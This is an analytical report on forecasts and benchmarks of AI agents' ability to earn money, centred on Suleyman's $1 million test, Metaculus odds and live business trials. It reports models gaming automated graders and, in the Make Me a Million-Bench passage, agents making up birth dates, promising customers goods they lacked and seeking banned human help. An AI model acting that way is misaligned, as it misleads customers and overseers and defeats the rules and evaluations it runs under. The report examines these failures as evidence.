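The time needed to check a model's work also affects how useful the model is at a given score. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to do a GDPval task and one hour to check a model's attempt, and redoes the task if the attempt is bad. If the model succeeds half the time, the expert spends an average of 4.5 hours per task. The model saves time as long as it succeeds more than one time in seven. On a 29-hour freelance project with the same one-hour check, it would have to succeed about 3.4 percent of the time, which no agent did in 2025. The real threshold is higher, because checking a 29-hour project properly would surely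 take more than an hour.

Evidence from AI laboratories is similarly mixed. The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices by mid-August, and $2,400 by October. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI doesn't expect research progress to grow as fast as this usage, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time. However, a November METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, Newsroom America reports. Outsiders can't properly assess that estimate because, according to Naam, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

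### When the test becomes the goal

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Before anyone trains for a test, a high score usually comes from the ability the test is meant to measure. Once a score brings customers or prestige, developers look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not involve improving that ability.

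Each paid-work test can be gamed in its own way. OpenAI released 220 of GDPval's tasks along with a public automated grader, which lets other researchers check its results but also lets developers adjust a model until the grader scores its work highly. Human graders may prefer an attractive slide deck to a plain one with better figures. A model trained on METR-style tasks can learn to pass the automated check without solving the problem, so METR's staff review suspicious runs by hand.

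OpenAI's internal measure has a different weakness, because the people who supply the tasks work for the company that wants the number to rise. Even without cheating, researchers could raise the success rate by splitting a two-day problem into ten small tasks that agents handle well. The researchers would still be doing the hard part, deciding how to split the problem. A classifier with a slightly lower bar for success would also raise the rate.

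Some of these problems have practical remedies. Testers can keep tasks secret, replace them regularly and have outsiders grade a sample of the results. METR already refuses to run its private tasks through any provider that stores the data. Testers can also track a second measure that nobody is rewarded for, such as how much of the agents' code is still in use six months later, and investigate if it diverges from the test scores. OpenAI could publish now the success rate, range of tasks and limit on human help that would define its 2028 goal, and let an outside organisation decide whether its system has met them.

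## When was the $1 million test supposed to be passed, and how have the forecasts held up?

In June 2023, before he published his $1 million test, Suleyman expected AI to pass it within two years, according to Fortune. In his own article a month later, he wrote more cautiously that something like this "could be as little as two years away", which gives the earliest plausible date, not the most likely one. No AI is known to have passed by mid-2025, so the prediction Fortune reported was wrong, though in his article he had only called a pass by then possible.

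### Suleyman's changing dates

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he allowed more time. Mok (2024), in *Google DeepMind cofounder says AI can act like an entrepreneur and inventor*, quotes him as "pretty sure" that AI would have the necessary abilities "within the next five years, certainly before the end of the decade", and reports that he expected these abilities to be cheap and widely available. The World Economic Forum (2024) published his description of the test as whether an AI could act "like an entrepreneur". Mok's report of the forecast mentions no sum of money, so an AI that ran a modest business at a profit might fulfil it.

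In December 2025, Suleyman discussed the $1 million test again on the podcast Moonshots. A summary of the interview, *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), reports that he expected agents to pass within two years, or by about 2027, and TeamDay's *Mustafa Suleyman* gives the same date. Another summary, TeamDay's *Mustafa Suleiman on the Coming Age of AI Agents*, makes the weaker claim that such agents are "within view" in the next couple of years.

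The following month he restated the test without a date, asking whether an agent could "legally" turn $100,000 into $1 million, as quoted in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026). The added word "legally" rules out income from invoices like those Qwen sent to strangers for work it hadn't done.

In a Financial Times interview in February 2026, Suleyman brought the date forward. According to Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), he believed that models would pass the test that year, and he pointed to agents already in use that take actions on a computer. That forecast is almost certainly wrong. Only weeks of 2026 remain, so a business that makes its money in "a few months" would have to be well under way by now, and every online business that agents are known to have started this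 year has lost money or earned nothing. Under the stricter pass criteria set out earlier, which require 12 months of trading and 90 days for refunds and late bills, an agent that started on the day of the interview couldn't finish until May 2027.

| Date of forecast | What Suleyman predicted | About the $1 million test? | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June and July 2023 | A pass in two years, or in "as little as" two | Yes | Mid-2025 | Expired, no known pass |
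| January 2024 | AI able to act as an entrepreneur, cheaply and widely available | Partly: no sum of money | January 2029, or the end of the decade at the latest | Not yet due |
| December 2025 | A pass within about two years | Yes | About the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2025 | An agent able to buy someone's Christmas presents | No | December 2026 | Due now |
| February 2026 | A pass in 2026 | Yes | End of 2026 | Weeks left, no known pass |
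| February 2026 | Most computer-based professional tasks automated in 12 to 18 months | No | February to August 2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2026 | AI better than people at "many, if not most" digital knowledge-work tasks | No | 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Not yet due |

Suleyman's forecasts about office work are easy to confuse with those about the test, partly because he made two of them in the same interview. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) quotes his February prediction of "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks". The Financial Times's post about the interview, reproduced in TechSpot's *AI could wipe out most white collar jobs* (2026), went further, saying that most of accountants' and lawyers' work would be "fully automated".

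By December, Suleyman had changed the "most, if not all" of his February forecast to "many, if not most". He told a Fortune conference that models would exceed human performance on that share of digital knowledge work "likely in '27, but certainly by '28" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). Lichtenberg calls this "slightly roomier" than the February forecast. The final deadline moved back by 16 months, and the claim also became weaker, because a firm can keep employing accountants for years after a model outperforms them.

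Neither claim implies the other. An AI could do most of an accountant's tasks but be unable to work out what to sell, or it could make $1 million from one popular product but be very bad at auditing. The Christmas forecast is even less similar to the test. When an interviewer for Bloomberg (2025) asked whether he could be buying his presents through an autonomous agent in a year's time, Suleyman called it "highly likely". Agents in live deployments already buy things online with their own payment cards, but getting strangers to pay them is much harder.

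According to *Moonshots EP 216*, he expected business to come early because he thought the economic test would be easier than AI for science. Companies, he reasoned, have plenty of records of how work gets done and people on hand to correct an agent, while science requires new knowledge. So far the opposite has happened, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem in the same month that Bottleneck Labs reported seven agents earning nothing. Mathematics may be a special case, since a computer can check a proof immediately. Laboratory science could still prove harder than business, as he expected.

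### What the public forecasts imply

Public forecasters have been much more doubtful. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that an AI will carry out Suleyman's instruction before 2030 at 13 percent in October 2024, 16.3 percent in January 2025 and 17.8 percent in November 2025, the latest available reading. In April 2025, Manifold traders gave a 15 percent chance of a pass by their question's deadline of August 2026. No credible report of a pass is known to have appeared in time, so by the question's criteria the answer is no.

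These percentages are hard to compare because they cover different periods. One way to compare them is to convert each into a yearly rate, the chance of a pass in any one year if that chance stays the same until the deadline. For a probability P over T years, the rate is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). The latest Metaculus reading gives 1 − 0.822^(1/4.1), or about 5 percent a year. Suleyman gave no probability with his two-year forecasts, but "expects" must mean at least even odds. Even odds over two years give 1 − 0.5^(1/2), or about 29 percent a year.

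| Forecast | Chance of a pass | Time to deadline | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2024 | 13% | 5.2 years | 2.6% |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | 16.3% | 5 years | 3.5% |
| Manifold, April 2025 | 15% | 1.3 years | 12% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | 17.8% | 4.1 years | 4.7% |
| Even odds within two years | 50% | 2 years | 29% |

Suleyman and the Metaculus forecasters disagreed by a factor of about six. If his rate held from November 2025, the chance of a pass by 2030 would be 76 percent instead of 17.8 percent. The chance of a pass within two years would be about 9 percent at the forecasters' rate.

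The Metaculus probability rose by less than five points in 13 months. The deadline was also getting closer, so even an unchanged probability would have implied a higher yearly rate. Together, these changes raised the yearly rate by more than three-quarters. A constant rate is a simplification because agents are improving, so most of the chance probably lies in 2028 and 2029.

Relying on any of these numbers would be a mistake. Only 58 people had forecast on the Metaculus question, one more than in October 2024, and some of them may not have looked at it for a year. The spread of their forecasts widened from 3 to 30 percent in January 2025 to 8 to 61 percent in November, though even 61 percent is only about 20 percent a year. The Manifold price came from 11 people betting play money. The latest Metaculus forecast is a year old, so it predates GPT-6 Astra and all the live online businesses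 described earlier.

More traders bet on a smaller test, but they were no more confident that an AI would pass it. In Manifold Markets' *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*, they bet on whether an AI would do so by 2026, starting with no more than $100. The criteria exclude gambling and anything else where somebody could launch many agents and wait for one to get lucky, which is the main loophole in Suleyman's wording. In December 2025, the market's 52 traders put the chance at 11 percent. Even that was probably too high so close to the deadline. Thinly traded markets often overprice unlikely events, because betting against them ties up money for a small return.

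Metaculus users seem to find it easier to imagine an AI making money dishonestly. On a question listed beside the $1 million one, they give an 80 percent chance that someone will report by the end of 2028 that an AI system has successfully blackmailed a person for more than $1,000. That would take only one victim, whereas passing the $1 million test would take thousands of customers or a few very large ones.

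### A test that nobody has taken

An expired date is real evidence against Suleyman's forecast, but it hardly refutes it. Suppose that in July 2023 somebody thought the yearly chance of a pass was equally likely to be 29 percent or 5 percent. The chance of reaching December 2026 without a pass would be 31 percent at the higher rate and 84 percent at the lower one. After those three and a half years without a pass, that person should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to about 27 percent.

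But the calculation assumes that people were trying all along, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has given an agent $100,000 and told it to make $1 million online. Luna's shop came closest in budget, with $100,000 to spend, but it only had to make a profit. The closest test in design was Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench, which gave each business 1 percent of that amount and about three days.

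If nobody runs the test, the lack of a pass doesn't show that AI lacks the ability. A pass requires somebody to run the test and the agent to succeed, so the Metaculus forecast of 17.8 percent combines the two chances. Two people could therefore agree on that figure but disagree sharply about what AI can do. If there is a 90 percent chance of a serious, public attempt before 2030, the figure implies that the attempt has about a one in five chance of success. If the chance of an attempt is only 30 percent, the figure implies about three in five.

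Companies have good reasons not to run the test. An attempt would most likely fail and lose money, and the agent's owner would be responsible for what it sold and anyone it misled. Suleyman wanted a pause before anyone tried. A company whose agent could pass might also prefer to make the money quietly, in which case the public would not know that the test had been passed.

On the other hand, an agent that could reliably multiply money by ten would be worth running repeatedly, and somebody would surely have noticed the opportunity. The lack of reports of such an agent is some evidence that the ability is missing. The failures of the small live businesses are better evidence, because those agents actually tried to make money. An agent that can't yet turn $1,000 into $1,001 is unlikely to be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million, although three days was a very short trial.

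### Reasons to expect a later date

Reliability comes first. Over months of trading, an agent has to keep working and keep its judgement, and in the short live runs many did neither. Bottleneck Labs found that almost every agent in its 72-hour contest chose to sleep most of the time, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Faisal reports that in the Make Me a Million-Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. It rejected an order for a Santa Claus actor even though one was available within the 24 hours.

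Legal and payment systems expect a person, so an AI agent may have to choose between lying and getting stuck. Astra would not agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses, and it asked for a person's help 21 times although the rules banned this. Claude Fable 5.2 would not enter a false birth date on a form, and both agents got stuck. Gemini 4 Neon got through more of these obstacles than the others, but partly by lying. According to Faisal, it twice made up a birth date, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. These obstacles would delay a fully autonomous pass much more than a pass of Suleyman's own version, which lets a person handle the paperwork.

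Competition may be the most lasting problem. All 12 sales in the Make Me a Million-Bench came through Google ads, where a new shop bids against established sellers for the same customers. Fable turned 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. A better model would help, but making ten times the stake within months requires an advantage that other sellers lack, and they could rent the same model for a few dollars.

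This puts Suleyman's Davos forecast in some tension with his test. He expected entrepreneurial AI to be cheap, widespread and possibly open source by the end of the decade. If that happens, thousands of agents will notice the same gap in the market at about the same time, and the profits will disappear. The test would be easier for the first capable agent than for the ten-thousandth. AI could therefore transform retail without any single agent making $1 million, so a forecaster could expect that transformation and still sensibly bet against a pass.

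Many specialists think that AI leaders' dates in general are too early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts, found that the vast majority of the experts' forecasts "fall far short" of AI laboratory heads' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In February, Angelo contrasted Suleyman's office-work forecast with a 2025 Thomson Reuters report, in which lawyers, accountants and auditors were using AI for narrow tasks such as document review, with only marginal productivity gains.

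### Reasons to expect an earlier date

But the same experts have a poor record on how fast AI improves. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Specialists gave it 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). In November 2025, the median expert in the survey by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Ten months later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes.

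METR's time horizons also grew faster than forecasters expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase forecasters had expected by the end of the year had already happened.

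Agents are also improving quickly at simulated business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished the simulated year with an average of $15,515, 61 percent more than the previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's researchers saw their agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks double between March and October.

Even the losses in the live tests may be smaller than they sound. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales in the Make Me a Million-Bench and took in about $698, mostly from funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders, but lost about $1,000 across its five businesses. If it had converted clicks at the typical human rate of 4 percent, its revenue would have been about $1,640, which would have erased most of that loss if the extra orders cost almost nothing to fulfil. Faisal writes that Andon Labs concluded the best models can't yet run a profitable business on their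 own but are getting close. These figures exclude the cost of computing, which Andon Labs did not publish and which made up most of the losses in Bottleneck Labs' contest.

Breaking even is a long way from a tenfold return, and the progress that surprised forecasters was mostly in mathematics and programming, where developers can train a model against an automatic check. No such check exists for whether strangers will want a product, short of trying to sell it to them. The forecasters' record is a reason to move the date earlier, but it is a much better guide to progress on mathematics benchmarks than to success in retail. A chance of 5 percent a year seems reasonable for a documented pass, which needs somebody to pay for the attempt and publish it, but looks too low for agents gaining the ability to pass.

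### How the choice of target moves the date

Forecasters give much later dates for AGI. In the same 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. Panel members forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

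Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80 percent chance. The median expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40 percent than to 50, and it reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. The experts gave a 25 percent conditional chance of AGI by 2039, or about 20 percent overall. Metaculus forecasters gave nearly the same chance that the $1 million test would be passed before 2030. At that probability, the date for the test is about nine years earlier than the date for AGI, although some of the difference may come from asking different people.

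The survey allows a cleaner comparison between AGI and a narrower target because the same people forecast both. The narrower target was an AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Experts expected it in 2030 and superforecasters in 2028, about 20 years before their dates for AGI. A panel member can expect AI to do a day's programming reliably by the end of this decade but not to beat top professionals everywhere until the middle of the century. In September, OpenAI's president announced "the AGI era", according to Live Science, so he and the panel must be using different definitions.

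The date for the Institute's definition is later partly because the definition is so strict. It covers every occupation, so one profession that is hard to automate could delay the date for years. The cost limit excludes a system that is capable but too expensive, and the panel has to agree that the definition has been met, which could take time even after the ability exists. The $1 million test has none of these conditions, and an agent could pass it with one kind of work and one good product.

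A narrow target may still be hard to check. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved its forecasts slightly earlier, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition is clear enough, but no company will ever have to make that choice, so people could argue for years about whether such an AI had arrived. The $1 million test could at least be checked against a bank statement.

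In their April 2026 RAND review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent disagreement about dates comes from people forecasting different things, such as when an ability exists, when firms use it, and when it transforms society. Even with a fixed definition, the wording of a survey question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. But they also find that a lot of disagreement remains when everyone has the same definition and information. People with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

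The record of the $1 million test supports both halves of that finding. Metaculus forecasters all judged the same wording, yet their estimates ranged from 8 to 61 percent. Suleyman, who wrote that wording, moved his own date from 2027 to 2026 in two months. The concrete target did not make anyone's forecast more stable, but it did make one forecast checkable by 2025. The review counts a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, since nobody can tell which forecasters to trust until some of their dates have passed.
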